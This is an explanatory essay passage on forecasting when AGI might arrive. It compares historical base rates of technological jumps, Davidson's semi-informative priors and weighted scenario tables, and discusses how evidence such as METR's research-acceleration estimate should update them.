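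The average trend had 0.001 of these jumps a year, so the chance of one over five years is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5 percent. But on average, 1.4 percent of a trend's new data points were jumps. If an AI measure gets five new records a year, it gets 25 in five years, and the chance that at least one is a jump is 1 − 0.986^25, or about 30 percent. The two estimates are based on the same history but differ by a factor of 60.

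| Trends included | Unit | Rate | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | Year | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| All 38 | New data point, five a year | 1.4% | 30% |
| Only those with a large, robust jump | Year | 0.2% | 1% |
| Only those with a large, robust jump | New data point, five a year | 4.9% | 72% |

The two units would give the same answer for a trend with a new record about every 14 years. AI records come about 70 times as often. If companies split the same progress among twice as many releases, the calculation would cover 50 records and give a 51 percent chance, even though the technology was improving no faster. The formula doesn't account for each release being a smaller step and so less likely to be a jump.

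Counting by years gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as 2026, when far more people and money are going into research. The annual rate could therefore be much too low for a modern field.

Both rates also come from trends that AI Impacts chose because they looked likely to jump. About 32 percent of them did, compared with perhaps one in ten technologies overall. Cutting both rates by two-thirds to correct for this selection lowers the five-year chances to about 0.2 percent and 11 percent, which are still far apart.

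A "hundred-year jump" also makes little sense in a field whose trends are a few years old. At 14 ECI points a year, it would be a jump of 1,400 points, and GPT-5 scored only 24 points above GPT-4. Even a ten-year jump is hard to imagine on METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it doubles 41 times in ten years, which would turn 12 hours into about 3 billion years.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of a smaller jump, such as the two-year one described above. AI Impacts recorded only jumps of more than ten years, so it has no frequency for two-year jumps. They should be more common than century-long ones, but its data do not show by how much. The historical figures do not rule out a 10 percent chance of a two-year jump, but that estimate is a judgement, and anyone who makes it should expect other careful people to say 3 or 20 percent.

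### A starting estimate for AGI itself

Many people care about a jump because it could bring AGI sooner, and one can estimate the chance of AGI directly from history. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is.

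One method uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If AGI has failed to appear for n years, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that it will appear in the next year. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a chance of 1 in 66 that it would appear in 2021 and about 20 percent that it would appear by 2036.

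The rule's starting point is a problem because, with no failures yet, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

Davidson replaced the initial 50 percent with a lower chance, 1/N, chosen by looking at comparable projects. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

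1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The number v sets how quickly failure lowers the estimate, and a smaller v lowers it faster. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, the chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

His central choice for N was 300. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent. With 70 failures by the end of 2026, the chance for the next five years is 5 ÷ 374, or 1.3 percent. The table shows how much these estimates depend on the initial chance.

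| Chance in the first year of research | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 | AGI within five years, as seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 6.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Davidson called these "semi-informative priors" because he based the initial chance on some knowledge of how long hard projects take. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. He also used data on famous mathematical conjectures, each of which had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

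Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort when a field is growing. Davidson repeated the calculation using growth in total research work, which gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and using growth in the computing power of the largest AI systems, which gave 15 percent. After combining the methods and allowing for a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

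The method is useful against the common argument that seventy years of failure show that AGI is far away. If the annual chance of success started at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure would lower it only to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks the chance is far lower would need another reason, such as a belief that AGI was always likely to take thousands of years.

But the method does not account for how close AI has come to AGI. It counts any year without AGI as a failure, which slightly lowers the estimated chance of AGI, even if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that year. Davidson listed this omission as a weakness and thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the AI of 2020 was nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes them too low.

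The result is therefore only a starting point, which a forecaster can use Bayes's rule to update on everything that has happened since. To raise 1.3 percent to 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about 18 times as probable if AGI is within five years than if it is not. Recent progress may be that informative, but nobody can calculate the ratio exactly.

### Four paths and their weights

Another approach is to list the ways progress could go, give each a probability, and estimate the chance of AGI under each. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judged all four plausible but gave none a probability. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken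 off.

The LEAP panel's figures for 2030, which Wladawsky-Berger gives as 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, are forecasts of how panel members will vote, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid.

The table below uses the ECI to distinguish the paths over the five years to the end of 2031. In a stall, the record rises by an average of less than 7 points a year, where 7 is half the recent pace. If the trend continues, it rises by 7 to 28 points a year, and in an acceleration by more than 28. Any future with a single advance of at least 28 points above trend counts as a jump, whatever happens before or after it. All the percentages are illustrative assumptions.

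| Path | Chance of AGI within five years on this path | Starting weights | Stall more likely | Acceleration more likely | Jump more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Trend continues | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Acceleration | 70% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Jump | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall chance of AGI within five years** | | **41%** | **29%** | **51%** | **44%** |

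The overall chance is the sum of each path's weight multiplied by its chance of AGI. With the starting weights, the sum is 2 + 12 + 21 + 6 = 41 percent. Acceleration has the highest chance of AGI because it would deliver more than ten years' worth of progress at the recent pace, while a two-year jump on top of the usual trend would deliver about seven years' worth.

Doubling the weight on a jump, with the added weight taken from the trend, raises the total by only 3 points. Moving 20 points of weight from acceleration to a stall lowers it by 12 points. On these assumptions, a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends less on the chance of a jump than on whether the pace of the past two years will last.

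The second column matters at least as much as the weights and is harder to check. If the chance of AGI on the existing trend were 50 percent instead of 30, the starting total would rise from 41 to 49 percent with the same weights. No benchmark can determine the chance of AGI on the existing trend, because nobody knows which score would amount to AGI.

### Evidence that should move the weights

New evidence should raise the weight of the paths on which it was most likely. Suppose outside evaluators found that AI had doubled a second leading company's pace, and the chance of such a finding was 60 percent on the acceleration path, 20 percent on each of the trend and jump paths, and 10 percent in a stall. Multiplying each path's starting weight by its chance, then scaling the results to add up to 100 percent, raises the weight on acceleration from 30 to 60 percent. The overall chance of AGI within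 five years rises from 41 to 55 percent.

METR's study of Anthropic is evidence of this kind. Infobae reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for the model Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. The study should raise the estimated chance of acceleration, but it covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

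The 2025 pilot survey suggests what else to look for. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration would rise from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' would barely move, from 20 to 20.5 percent. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on research tasks lasting a day, since many already expected that by 2027. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest abandoning the assumptions behind late forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

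A stall would look more likely if several companies released larger models that hardly improved on the last ones, or if investors stopped paying for new data centres. A slowdown could also be deliberate. KSL reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

A sudden jump is harder to predict than gradual progress. The clearest warning would be either a new method that is still worse than the best models but improving much faster, or a solution to a weakness that holds back many kinds of work, such as the inability to keep learning. A single very high benchmark score would be weaker evidence, especially on a new test with no earlier trend to compare it with.

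A result can beat a forecast even if the trend hasn't changed. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Progress may have accelerated, or the panel may have expected less than the existing trend implied. A forecaster should compare new results with the trend line before changing their estimate of the chance that progress is accelerating.

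### How an uncertain path changes the forecast

Sarma and colleagues point out that extending a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Allowing for these extends the range of possible dates both earlier and later. The table shows how many years AGI would take if it required another 84 to 140 ECI points, which is again an invented range.

| Pace | 84 points | 112 points | 140 points |
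|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 14 points a year | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 28 points a year | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A forecaster who was sure of the middle pace would expect AGI in 6 to 10 years. One who thought the pace might halve or double would have to widen that range to 3 to 20 years. From the middle of the table, a jump of 28 points would bring AGI two years closer, while a complete five-year halt would delay it by five years.

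The range extends further on the late side because the wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. Real forecasts have the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, a median of 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

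If nobody can describe the remaining steps to AGI, nobody can tell how long they will take either. People often treat this uncertainty as a reason to expect AGI late, but it is equally consistent with AGI arriving soon. Ord's median estimate was twelve years away, yet he still gave about a 1 in 5 chance of AGI within five years. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient date in the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

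Nonlinear progress can mean a stall as well as a jump, so it is the opposite mistake to expect AGI soon just because it could come at any moment. In the scenario table, a forecaster who became less sure of the trend might take 20 points from its starting weight and split them equally between a stall and an acceleration. The overall chance of AGI within five years would rise only from 41 to 43 percent, because the two changes almost cancel out. A much larger change in either direction would require evidence that one of those paths had become more likely than the other.
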